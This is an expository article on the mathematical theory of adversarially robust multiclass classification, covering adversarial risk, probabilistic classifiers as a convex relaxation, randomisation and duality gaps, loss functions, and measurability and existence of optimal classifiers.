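# Probabilistic classifiers and convex relaxation in adversarially robust multiclass classification

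## The classification problem and the attacker

Adversarially robust classification is the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers whose inputs an opponent can tamper with. A classifier is a rule that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes; the problem is multiclass when the list has more than two. A robust classifier must get most inputs right even after the opponent has moved each one a short distance in the most damaging direction. Much of the theory concerns the best possible rule for a given source of data. Researchers often let the rule return a probability for each class instead of one label, which makes the best rule easier to find and sometimes changes how well the best rule performs.

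The best-known case of tampering comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). They then raised or lowered each number encoding the image by 0.007, whichever increased the network's error. That is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. People cannot tell the two pictures apart, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

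Such small changes can do this because there are so many of them. If a classifier computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, an attacker who shifts each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. This total grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel moves by only ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifts of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read digits altered that much.

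Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that barely perceptible perturbations can fool deep networks, and that the same perturbation can fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists earlier examples, including 2004 work on spam filters.

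Recent models still have this weakness. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a case in which a visually subtle change to an image leads a multimodal reasoning model to a wrong answer. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 networks trained to resist attack with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust network labelled 93.6% of untouched images and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly, while the best ordinary network reached 99.5% on untouched images. These results don't show whether the robust network's errors on the other quarter of attacked images come from poor training or from a limit that no classifier could beat. Distinguishing the two requires a definition of the problem that doesn't refer to any network.

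### The data and the Bayes classifier

Let X be the set of possible inputs, with a distance d(x, x′) between any two inputs. For images, the distance is often the largest change in any single pixel value (the max norm, written ℓ∞), and sometimes Euclidean distance. The labels are 1 to K, and each data point is an input paired with its true label, drawn from a probability distribution μ.

*On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) splits μ by class. For a set A of inputs, let μ_i(A) be the probability that the input falls in A and its label is i. This gives K class measures μ_1, ..., μ_K. The total mass μ_i(X) is the frequency of class i, so the K masses add up to one, and no single μ_i is a probability distribution. If 40% of the photographs show cats, the cat measure has total mass 0.4, spread over the inputs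 in proportion to how often each appears with the label "cat".

A hard classifier f gives each input x exactly one label f(x). The 0-1 loss charges one for a wrong label and nothing for a right one, so that all mistakes count the same. The ordinary risk of f is its expected loss, which is just its error rate:

R(f) = Σ_i μ_i({x : f(x) ≠ i}).

Write p(i | x) for the probability that the true label is i when the input is x. The rule with the lowest risk then follows in two lines:

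R(f) = 1 − (probability that f(x) is the true label) = 1 − E[p(f(x) | x)].

The label at x affects only the term for x, so the best choice at each x is the i with the largest p(i | x).

This rule is the Bayes classifier. Where two classes tie, either label can be used. The following small example has three inputs, a, b and c, and three classes. Each entry is the mass of that input under μ_i.

| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Bayes label |
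|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1 |
| b | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 |
| c | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 3 |
| Class frequency | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | |

The Bayes classifier picks the class with the largest entry in each row. It is right with probability 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.11 = 0.61, so its risk is 0.39, the lowest possible. At c it picks a class that is right only 44% of the time (0.11 out of 0.25), because each of the other two classes is less likely. These calculations do not use the distances between a, b and c.

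### What the attacker may do

This is what NIST calls an evasion attack, in which the attacker does not interfere with training but modifies inputs once the classifier is in use. The theory also assumes a white-box attacker, one with full knowledge of the system. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST's main reason for studying white-box attackers is that they test a system against the worst case. A classifier that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one who can make the same changes to inputs.

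The order of play is fixed. First comes the classifier f. Then the attacker, who knows f and also the true label of each input, replaces x by any point x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. The number ε is the budget. For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in the max norm, which lets every pixel value move by about 3% of its range. The true label stays what it was before the move. (Some authors use "adversarial" for a different problem, among them Fathony, Asif and colleagues (2018), in *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification*, where the worst case ranges over conditional label distributions and nobody moves the inputs.)

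The adversarial risk of a hard classifier is the probability of drawing an input that has, somewhere within the budget, a point with a wrong label:

R_ε(f) = Σ_i μ_i({x : f(x′) ≠ i for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε}).

Equivalently, f counts as correct on an input of class i only if it assigns the label i to every point in the ball of radius ε around that input. When X is infinite, the set in the formula may not be measurable, and the definition then needs more care. At ε = 0 the ball is a single point and the formula gives the ordinary risk, so the best rule is again the Bayes classifier, as *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) notes. Raising ε never lowers the risk of a given rule, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make every move that a smaller one allowed.

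Suppose that a, b and c in the table are the only possible inputs, that a and b are at distance 1 from each other and c is farther from both, and that an attacker has a budget of 1. The attacker can turn a into b and b into a, but cannot change c. Since the Bayes classifier labels a and b differently, the attacker can make it misclassify every input at a or b, whatever its class. At c, the usual error of 0.14 remains, so the classifier's adversarial risk is 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.14 = 0.89. A rule that gives label 1 to both a and b, and label 3 to c, is right with probability 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.46 with or without the attacker, so its ordinary and adversarial risks are both 0.54. Its ordinary risk is higher than the Bayes classifier's 0.39, but no hard rule has a lower adversarial risk against this attacker.

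The Bayes classifier can have the largest possible adversarial risk. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) gives a distribution on two points, x_0 and x_1, each with probability 1/2 and closer together than the budget. Let x_0 always belong to class 1 and x_1 to class 2. The Bayes classifier labels both correctly and has ordinary risk 0. But the attacker can swap the two points, which makes the adversarial risk 1. A constant classifier that always predicts class 1 has adversarial risk 1/2. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) also makes this comparison.

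No classifier beats 1/2 here, because the attacker can send both points to x_0, and any single label f gives x_0 is wrong for one of the two classes. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) build their two-class theory on the observation that when the attacker can make two examples of different classes look identical, any rule gets at most one of them right.

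Whether the attacker matters depends on how far apart the classes are. If every two data points with different labels lie more than 2ε apart, the ε-balls around them do not overlap, so a classifier that gives each ball the label of its centre has zero adversarial risk. For two classes whose labels may be random, *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* proves that the attacker raises the lowest achievable risk unless some Bayes classifier has a strict margin, meaning that inputs almost never fall within the attacker's budget of a point that the classifier labels differently.

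### Does the true label survive the move?

The two-point example depends on the convention that x_0 keeps its label even when the attacker has moved it to x_1. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, find the convention natural in many applications but call it "simply a modeling choice". It is hard to dispute in the case of the panda. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) also judges errors against the label that people gave to the unmodified image, and points out that the definition of adversarial examples does not require them to be imperceptible.

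The fixed-label convention begins to fail at larger budgets. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label at the usual budget of 8/255, so human accuracy also levels off near 90%. Some of the errors counted against a network under this convention are therefore not real mistakes.

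*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) instead defines robustness relative to a base classifier, which might be a human judge. If the base classifier is a Bayes classifier, any rule that minimises the paper's combination of ordinary and adversarial risk is also a Bayes classifier, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. This definition seems better when the attacker has really turned an example of one class into an example of another. But it requires a trustworthy judge for every point the attacker can reach, and data sets label only the original inputs. The fixed-label convention requires only μ, d and ε, which probably explains much of its appeal to theorists.

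### A floor for every architecture

For given μ, d and ε, the lowest adversarial risk over all measurable rules is a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every model, since a model with a fixed network architecture can represent only some of those rules. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) make this argument for any number of classes in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*. Hard classifiers are likewise a subset of probabilistic ones, so the lowest risk over probabilistic classifiers is also a lower bound for hard classifiers. García Trillos and colleagues (2022) call a learner that can choose any measurable rule agnostic to any specific model, and they interpret the problem as a robust generalisation of the Bayes classifier.

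Such a floor is useful because attacks give only a lower bound on a network's adversarial risk, since they search the ball around an image imperfectly. Bhagoji and colleagues attach this caveat to their own tests, and it applies equally to the 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison, which comes from a standard battery of four attacks. Many published defences looked good until somebody attacked them harder; NIST reports that one study alone circumvented 13 of them. A floor computed from the data does not change when a better attack appears. If it is high, no defence can work at that budget. If it is well below the adversarial error of trained networks, the difference comes from the models or their training.

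The second conclusion is weaker than it may look. For the max norm, Bhagoji and colleagues found the two classes they took from each image collection so well separated that the bound was not very informative, so they focused on Euclidean distance. A rule that only labels the balls around a finite set of images may achieve a lower bound near zero, but it doesn't help classify a new image. Such a bound shows that a robust rule exists for these data, but not whether anyone can learn it from examples.

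Finding the floor is also harder than finding the Bayes classifier. Each input can be labeled separately when there is no attacker, but with an attacker the label at b affects whether the rule gets credit at a, and a chain of such overlaps can connect the whole data set. With N inputs and K classes, there are K^N hard rules to try, which is 27 for the table above and 10^1000 for a thousand inputs in ten classes.

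## Deterministic and probabilistic classifiers, and why convexity matters

The K^N hard rules are difficult to search because nothing lies between them. Many optimisation methods move gradually from one candidate towards a better one, which works best when the set of candidates is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

We can average two labels by writing label i as the vector e_i, which has a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. Averaging the label numbers would be meaningless, because class 2 is not a compromise between classes 1 and 3. In the three-input example of the last section, the Bayes classifier gives b the label 2, or (0, 1, 0), while the rule that does best under attack gives it the label 1, or (1, 0, 0). Their average at b is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which is not a label. The average of any two hard classifiers that disagree somewhere is likewise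 not a hard classifier, so the set of hard classifiers is not convex.

### The set of probabilistic classifiers

We can fix this by including the averages. The probability simplex Δ is the set of all vectors of K non-negative numbers that sum to one, and its corners are e_1, ..., e_K. A probabilistic (or soft) classifier is a measurable function f that gives each input x a vector f(x) = (f_1(x), ..., f_K(x)) in Δ. Let F be the set of all such functions. A hard classifier is the special case where f(x) is always a corner, so results about F cover classifiers with and without randomness, as *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) points out.

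F is convex because, if f and g belong to F and t lies between 0 and 1, the entries of t f(x) + (1 − t) g(x) are non-negative and sum to t + (1 − t) = 1. Convex relaxation means replacing a non-convex set with a convex set that contains it, and García Trillos and colleagues (2023) describe F in these terms. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, refer to the "convexification" of the solution space.

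An extreme point of a convex set is a point that is not the midpoint of two other points of the set. The extreme points of F are exactly the hard classifiers:

- Suppose f is hard and is the midpoint of g and h. Where f(x) = e_i, the i-th entries of g(x) and h(x) average to one. Neither can exceed one, so both equal one, and g(x) = h(x) = e_i. Hence g and h are both f.
- Suppose f is not hard. Then at some input it gives positive probability to two classes, i and j. Let δ(x) be the smaller of f_i(x) and f_j(x). Shifting δ(x) from class j to class i at every x gives one classifier in F, and shifting it from i to j gives another. The two differ, and f is their midpoint.

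The relaxation therefore adds the points between the hard classifiers but no new corners. It also shortens the description. In the three-input example, nine numbers specify a member of F, even though F has 27 corners, one for each hard classifier.

Every f in F is also an average of hard classifiers, which can be selected using a single random number. Let U be uniform on [0, 1]. For each x, split [0, 1] into consecutive intervals of lengths f_1(x), ..., f_K(x), and let h_U(x) be the class whose interval contains U. For each fixed U, h_U is a hard classifier, and over the random choice of U, it gives x the label i with probability f_i(x).

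Suppose f(a) = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and f(b) = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If U is below 0.2, both inputs get label 1. If U is between 0.2 and 0.5, a gets label 1 and b gets label 2. If U is above 0.5, a gets label 2 and b gets label 3. Only three of the nine hard rules on these two inputs occur. With N inputs, the recipe uses at most N(K − 1) + 1 of the K^N rules, because each input contributes at most K − 1 cuts.

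Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, build randomised classifiers by drawing at random from a base family of hard classifiers. The draw may pick from a finite list (a randomised ensemble), or add noise to a network's weights or input. In each case f_i(x) is the probability that the drawn classifier labels x as i, so the randomised classifier also belongs to F.

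### Ordinary risk is linear

The 0-1 loss extends to F as

ℓ(f(x), i) = 1 − f_i(x),

where i is the true class. At a corner of the simplex this is the old loss, zero or one. Elsewhere it is the probability that a label drawn from f(x) is wrong. Since the class masses add up to one, the ordinary risk is

R(f) = Σ_i ∫ (1 − f_i(x)) dμ_i(x) = 1 − Σ_i ∫ f_i(x) dμ_i(x).

This function is linear along segments (strictly speaking it is affine, because of the constant 1):

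R(t f + (1 − t) g) = t R(f) + (1 − t) R(g).

R(f) is therefore the average of R(h_U) over the random number U. An average cannot be lower than every value in it, so at least one hard classifier h_U has a risk no higher than that of f. Without an attacker, then, enlarging the set of rules from hard classifiers to F does not lower the minimum risk. The relaxation is exact, and the Bayes classifier minimizes the risk over both sets.

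Soft solutions also exist, but only where classes tie for most probable. García Trillos and colleagues show that the minimisers in F are exactly the rules that give positive probability only to the most probable classes at x. The argument also works for smaller sets than the full set of measurable rules. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows that for a general family of classifiers, such as networks of one architecture, the best random mixture of members has the same ordinary risk as the members can reach on their own.

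### Adversarial risk is convex but not linear

With an attacker, the loss at x becomes the worst loss within the budget:

R_ε(f) = Σ_i ∫ sup_{x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε} (1 − f_i(x′)) dμ_i(x).

Here "sup", short for supremum, means the largest value, or the limit the values approach if they never reach it. For a hard classifier, the supremum is one if the classifier mislabels some point in the ball and zero otherwise, so the formula agrees with the earlier definition.

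To prove that R_ε is convex, fix a class i and an input x, and take any x′ within the budget. Then

1 − [t f_i(x′) + (1 − t) g_i(x′)] = t (1 − f_i(x′)) + (1 − t)(1 − g_i(x′)) ≤ t sup (1 − f_i) + (1 − t) sup (1 − g_i),

with both suprema over the ball around x. The right-hand side does not depend on x′, so it also bounds the supremum of the left-hand side. Integrating against μ_i and adding up the classes gives

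R_ε(t f + (1 − t) g) ≤ t R_ε(f) + (1 − t) R_ε(g).

The inequality can be strict because the attacker must choose a single move against the average of f and g, and the best move against f may differ from the best move against g.

Meunier and colleagues give an example on the real line. Half of the data sits at 0 and belongs to class A. A quarter sits at −1 and a quarter at 1, all of it in class B. The attacker can move each point by at most 1. Let f answer B to the left of −1/2 and A elsewhere, and let g answer B to the right of 1/2 and A elsewhere. Each has an ordinary risk of 1/4 and an adversarial risk of 1. The attacker moves the outer points to 0, where both rules answer A, and moves the point at 0 to −1 against f or to 1 against g. Against the mixture t f + (1 − t) g, moving the middle point to −1 succeeds with probability t, and moving it to 1 succeeds with probability 1 − t. The adversarial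 risk is therefore

1/2 + 1/2 · max(t, 1 − t),

which falls from 1 at either end of the segment to 3/4 in the middle.

A linear function on a segment always attains its minimum at an endpoint. Over F, it can have its minimum at a mixture only if the hard classifiers in the mixture (apart from a set of probability zero) are also minimisers. A nonlinear convex function can have its minimum at a soft classifier even when every extreme point of F is strictly worse.

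Probabilistic classifiers do not always achieve a lower adversarial risk than the best hard classifier. In the example on the line, the rule that always answers A has an adversarial risk of 1/2, which is lower than anything on the segment between f and g. No classifier in F does better, because the attacker can move all the data to 0. With two classes, some hard classifier always attains the minimum over F, but with three or more, there are data for which none does. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, call the difference between the lowest risk among hard classifiers and the lowest risk over F the randomisation gap. It is never negative, because F contains the hard classifiers.

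### What convexity makes easier

Convexity makes every local minimum of the adversarial risk a global minimum. If f is not optimal, some g in F has a lower adversarial risk. By the convexity inequality, every point on the segment from f to g, apart from f itself, also has a lower risk than f. Some of these points are arbitrarily close to f, so f is not a local minimum.

Hard classifiers have no such guarantee. In the three-input example, where the attacker can swap a and b, the rule that gives label 2 to a and b and label 3 to c has robust accuracy 0.06 + 0.20 + 0.11 = 0.37. Changing the label of only a or only b lets the attacker force errors on both inputs, and changing the label of c also lowers the accuracy. A search that changes one label at a time therefore stops here, although giving label 1 to both a and b would raise the accuracy to 0.46. In F, shifting probability from label 2 to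 label 1 at a and b together raises the robust accuracy steadily from 0.37 to 0.46.

Convexity also leads to duality. Suppose the attacker has to commit to a way of moving the data before the classifier is chosen, perhaps sending half the data at one input to one place and half to another. Choosing the classifier is then an ordinary classification problem on the moved data, and the lowest risk achievable on that data is a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every classifier. Meunier and colleagues prove that, for random mixtures of classifiers and bounded losses that satisfy a continuity condition, the largest of these lower bounds equals the lowest adversarial risk.

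A duality gap may remain when classifiers must be deterministic. Once the attack is fixed, the risk is linear in the classifier, so the best deterministic classifier does as well as the best probabilistic one. An attacker who commits first therefore achieves the same value against either type. Since the probabilistic problem has no duality gap, randomising lowers the optimal adversarial risk by the duality gap of the deterministic problem.

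When the set of inputs is finite, minimising the adversarial risk is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software can solve. For each input x and class i, the variable s_i(x) represents the probability of a correct answer under attack. The objective is to maximise Σ μ_i({x}) s_i(x), subject to s_i(x) ≤ f_i(x′) for every x′ that the attacker can reach from x, with each f(x′) in the simplex.

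In the three-input example, s_i(a) and s_i(b) are both at most m_i, the smaller of f_i(a) and f_i(b). Together, a and b therefore contribute at most 0.35 m_1 + 0.26 m_2 + 0.14 m_3 to the robust accuracy, where the m_i sum to at most one. This bound is largest at m_1 = 1, where it equals 0.35. Adding 0.11 from c gives 0.46, so the hard rule with an adversarial risk of 0.54 is also optimal in F.

The problem is still large. Real images have too many possible perturbations to list, so Dai and colleagues write one constraint for each conflict, which is a set of data points, all from different classes, whose ε-balls share a point. The number of possible conflicts is the product, over all classes, of one plus the number of data points in the class. With 100 images in each of ten classes, that is 101^10, or about 10^20.

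The adversarial risk is also not convex in the weights of a neural network. Kim and Kwon treat the problem over F as a simplified version of the training problem, which remains non-convex. One reason for the non-convexity is that swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. If the risk were convex in the weights, averaging the two lists could not increase it. But averaging makes the two units identical, which can increase the risk if the network relies on them to compute different things.

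### Ways to use a vector of probabilities

Most networks output a vector in the simplex at their last layer, so nearly every classifier in use looks like a member of F. The classifier's error rate depends on how that vector is used to choose a label. Suppose the output at some input is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25).

If the system draws a label at random with these probabilities, it is wrong 60% of the time when the true class is 1 and 65% of the time when it is 2. Dai et al. and Gnecco Heredia et al. (2023) interpret soft classifiers this way, and 1 − f_i(x) is the probability of an error only when the classifier is used like this.

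The system might instead report the vector as its confidence in each class. There is then no label to be right or wrong, and 1 − f_i(x) is a poor measure of the forecast. At the input c of the earlier example, the true class probabilities are 0.20, 0.36 and 0.44. Forecasting these probabilities gives an expected loss of 0.64, while forecasting (0, 0, 1) gives only 0.56. The extended 0-1 loss is therefore lower for a falsely certain forecast than for an accurate one, which does no harm when the aim is to choose a label but makes the optimal f useless as a guide to confidence.

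The usual practice is to output the class with the largest entry, here class 1. This turns f into a hard classifier, which is always right on this input if the true class is 1 and always wrong otherwise. Its adversarial risk can be higher or lower than R_ε(f), but is at most twice R_ε(f). This bound holds because if the largest entry at x′ belongs to a wrong class, the true class has probability at most 1/2, so the loss 1 − f_i(x′) is at least 1/2. But taking the largest entry of an optimal soft classifier does not always give an optimal hard one.

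The distinction also matters for ensembles of classifiers. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, contrast voting, where the majority decides the output, with sampling, where each classifier influences the output in proportion to its probability. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a randomised ensemble never has a higher adversarial risk than its worst member. It also shows that this bound can fail for the more common method of averaging the members' scores and choosing the class with the highest average. In its counterexample, averaging two linear classifiers in the plane produces a classifier with a higher adversarial risk than either of them.

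Methods that add noise to the input can also be probabilistic or deterministic. A probabilistic method classifies a single noisy copy and returns the result, which amounts to drawing a label from f(x). Randomised smoothing instead returns the label that noisy copies receive most often, and is deterministic if one can compute the probability of each label exactly.

### Whether the attacker sees the draw

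In the formula for R_ε(f), the attacker chooses x′ before the system draws the label. If the attacker instead learns U, and with it the hard classifier h_U, before moving the input, the expected loss is the average of R_ε(h_U) over U. Each R_ε(h_U) is at least as large as the lowest adversarial risk among hard classifiers, so their average is too. Randomising therefore cannot beat the best hard classifier when the attacker sees the draw. The same proof works for any random choice among hard classifiers.

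When the draw comes second, the attacker needs one x′ that works against many possible classifiers at once. For a data point of class i, compare

sup_{x′} P(h_U(x′) ≠ i) with P(h_U(x′) ≠ i for some x′ in the ball).

The left-hand quantity is the loss when the draw is hidden, and the right-hand one is the loss when the attacker sees it. The left can't exceed the right. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which each player tries to outguess the other, and prove that

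R_ε(f) = E[R_ε(h_U)] − (expected matching penny gap).

In the example on the line, with f and g equally likely, an attacker who knows which classifier was drawn always succeeds at the middle point, while an attacker who doesn't know succeeds half the time. The gap between their success rates is 1/2 at this point and zero at the other two. Half of the data lies at the middle point, so the expected gap is 1/4, which is the drop from 1 to 3/4.

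In a more extreme case from the same paper, the only data point sits at the origin, and the base family consists of all linear classifiers that label it correctly and have a boundary at distance exactly ε from it. The attacker can defeat each of these classifiers, but only by moving the point to the one place where the boundary touches the ε-ball around the origin. If the system draws the boundary's direction uniformly at random, hiding the draw from the attacker lowers the adversarial risk from 1 to 0. But this gain depends on the narrow choice of family, because a constant classifier with the correct label would also have zero risk without any randomness.

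The white-box attacker in this theory knows everything about the classifier except the outcome of the random draw, which the attacker also cannot influence. This assumption fails if the system takes its random numbers from a generator with a known seed. The randomness can also be fixed deliberately. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) argues that in critical decisions the same input should always get the same label, so it builds a deterministic classifier from random draws made in advance. It proves that with enough draws, this classifier's adversarial loss is very likely to stay close to the performance of the randomised original. An attacker who knows those draws faces a hard classifier, so the limit for hard classifiers applies.

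Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If the true class has probability 0.9 at the attacked point, a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, but twenty attempts with independent draws produce at least one error with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A hard classifier that is correct at that point stays correct on every attempt. Because R_ε(f) measures the average error rate, it is the wrong measure for a system that a single successful attack can compromise.

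### Changing the loss is a separate step

Most training procedures minimise the cross-entropy loss, −log f_i(x), instead of the 0-1 loss. This is also convex in f, and it is easy to confuse adopting it with the relaxation from hard classifiers to F. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, keep the two steps apart by holding F fixed and varying the loss. One of their families is

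ℓ_α(f(x), i) = (1 − f_i(x)^{1−α}) / (1 − α), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1.

Setting α = 0 gives the extended 0-1 loss, and letting α approach 1 gives cross-entropy. Every loss in the family is convex in f, and a supremum of convex functions is convex, so the adversarial risk is convex for each one.

Only α = 0 preserves the original problem. For deterministic classifiers, the extended 0-1 loss still equals the error rate, whereas cross-entropy is infinite for any wrong label. The solutions differ even without an attacker. At c, cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier outputs the true label probabilities, (0.20, 0.36, 0.44). Drawing labels from these probabilities would give an error rate of 64%, compared with 56% for always choosing the most likely label. So a probabilistic optimum under cross-entropy is not evidence that randomising lowers the error rate.

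García Trillos and García Trillos find that, when there is an attacker, the optimal rule for α below 1 can give some classes a probability of exactly zero, as it can under the 0-1 loss. Under cross-entropy, and for α above 1, the optimal rule gives every class a positive probability.

Because −log v is never smaller than 1 − v, a lower bound on the minimum adversarial 0-1 risk is also a lower bound on the minimum adversarial cross-entropy, though often a loose one. García Trillos and García Trillos obtain tighter bounds by solving the cross-entropy problem directly. On finite data, this is also a finite convex problem. For attacks with a fixed budget, the linear constraints on how much probability conflicting data points can share stay the same, and only the objective changes, from a weighted sum of probabilities to a weighted sum of their logarithms.

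## Exact definitions of adversarial risk and the existence of an optimum

The formula for adversarial risk takes a supremum over the points within the attacker's reach and integrates the result. If there are finitely many possible inputs, the formula is always well defined and some classifier attains the lowest value. When inputs vary continuously, the integral may be undefined, and even when it is defined, there could be an endless sequence of better classifiers and no best one. García Trillos and colleagues address both problems for any number of classes in *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification* by relating three models of the attacker.

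### Open balls, closed balls and moved distributions

In the open-ball model, the attacker can move an input by any distance less than ε. In the closed-ball model, the attacker can also move it by exactly ε, so the closed-ball risk R_closed(f) is the R_ε(f) of the last section. The open-ball risk has a strict inequality instead:

R_open(f) = Σ_i ∫ sup_{x′ : d(x, x′) < ε} (1 − f_i(x′)) dμ_i(x).

In the distributional model, the attacker replaces the class measures μ_1, ..., μ_K with new ones, ν_1, ..., ν_K, and pays for the change. The best classifier minimises

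sup_ν { R(f, ν) − C(μ, ν) },

where R(f, ν) is the ordinary risk of f on the new data and C(μ, ν) is the price. The price comes from optimal transport, the theory of moving mass at the least cost. A transport plan for class i specifies how much of the class's mass goes from any set S to any set T. Moving a unit of mass from x to x′ costs c(x, x′), and C(μ, ν) is the lowest total cost of turning every μ_i into ν_i. A plan may split the mass at one point among several destinations, but it cannot change labels or class frequencies.

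One choice of cost turns this into the closed-ball model:

c_ε(x, x′) = 0 if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and ∞ if d(x, x′) > ε.

The transport cost is zero for moves of up to ε and infinite for longer ones. Any plan of finite cost therefore keeps almost all the mass within ε of where it started, so the attacker gains no more than the suprema in R_closed. Conversely, the attacker can send each x of class i to a point where 1 − f_i attains or nearly attains its supremum over the closed ball around x, and so gain as much, or nearly as much, as in the closed-ball model.

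García Trillos and García Trillos give this argument but call it informal, because a rule that picks a destination for every x may be too irregular to define a transport plan. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, supply the missing step with the theory of measurable selections, which guarantees a choice of destinations regular enough to define one. Their result covers every f in F, so each classifier has the same risk in the distributional model with cost c_ε as in the closed-ball model, provided the closed-ball risk is well defined.

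### When the integral has no meaning

A measure assigns mass only to the sets in some σ-algebra, a collection that is closed under complements and countable unions. The usual σ-algebra consists of the Borel sets, the sets one can build from open sets with these operations. A function g is Borel measurable if the set where g exceeds t is Borel for every number t. We need this property to integrate g against μ_i.

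The members of F are Borel measurable, but their suprema over closed balls may not be. For a hard classifier, let A be the Borel set of points that it does not label i. The attacker can defeat the classifier on an input of class i exactly when the input lies in the closed ball of radius ε around some point of A, so the set of vulnerable inputs is the union of these balls. There are usually uncountably many of them, and a σ-algebra need only contain countable unions of its members. Pydi and Jog prove that for every ε > 0 there is a Borel set A whose union of balls is not Borel. In that case μ_i is not defined on the set of vulnerable inputs, and R_closed(f) is undefined.

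*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) states the problem for Euclidean spaces of dimension greater than one. It can't occur on the line, where a union of intervals of length 2ε is an open set plus at most countably many endpoints. It also can't occur in the open-ball model, because any union of open balls is open.

We can fix this by extending μ_i to more sets. For a finite Borel measure ν, the completion of the Borel σ-algebra is the σ-algebra generated by the Borel sets and all subsets of Borel sets with ν-mass zero, where these subsets also get mass zero. The universal σ-algebra consists of the sets that belong to the completion for every such ν. For each ν, a universally measurable set is therefore the union of a Borel set and a subset of a Borel set with ν-mass zero, so every μ_i extends uniquely to the universal σ-algebra.

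Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, give a short proof that the vulnerable inputs form a universally measurable set. The pairs (x, a) with a in A and d(x, a) ≤ ε form a Borel set in the product space, and the vulnerable inputs are its projection onto the first coordinate. A projection of a Borel set is always universally measurable, but it may not be Borel. García Trillos and colleagues therefore define R_closed with the extended measures, while keeping the classifiers Borel.

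Pydi and Jog also discuss a simpler remedy, which counts x as vulnerable if its distance to A, the infimum of d(x, a) over a in A, is at most ε. The set of these inputs is closed and therefore measurable, but this definition gives the attacker slightly too much power. For example, if A is the open interval (0, 1), the point −ε counts as vulnerable even though every point of A is more than ε away from it.

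### Whether the edge of the ball matters

Suppose that two classes each have mass 1/2, concentrated at the points x_1 and x_2 of a Euclidean space, and that these points are exactly 2ε apart. The open balls around them do not overlap. A classifier can give each ball the label of its centre, so the optimal open-ball risk is 0. The closed balls share the midpoint m, and the attacker can send both points there. The risk of any f is then at least

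1/2 (1 − f_1(m)) + 1/2 (1 − f_2(m)) = 1/2,

and a constant classifier attains this value. The optimal closed-ball risk is therefore 1/2.

The disagreement disappears if the budget changes at all. With a smaller budget, both optimal risks are 0, and with a larger one, both are 1/2. García Trillos and colleagues prove that, for any data, the optimal risks of the open-ball and closed-ball models agree for all but at most countably many budgets. Write V_open(ε) and V_closed(ε) for these optimal risks. For any δ > 0, a closed ball of radius ε contains the open ball of radius ε and fits inside the open ball of radius ε + δ, so

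V_open(ε) ≤ V_closed(ε) ≤ V_open(ε + δ).

V_open never decreases as the budget grows, so each of its jumps skips over a different rational number, and there can be only countably many jumps. At any budget where V_open does not jump, letting δ shrink to zero shows that the two optimal risks are equal.

At such a budget, every optimal classifier for closed balls is also optimal for open balls. The converse is false. García Trillos and colleagues suggest it in their discussion, but their theorem doesn't include it. Suppose the budget is 1 and all the data sits at 0 on the line and belongs to class 1. The classifier that assigns label 1 strictly between −1 and 1 and label 2 elsewhere has an open-ball risk of 0, which is optimal. Its closed-ball risk is 1, which isn't optimal, because always assigning label 1 gives a closed-ball risk of 0.

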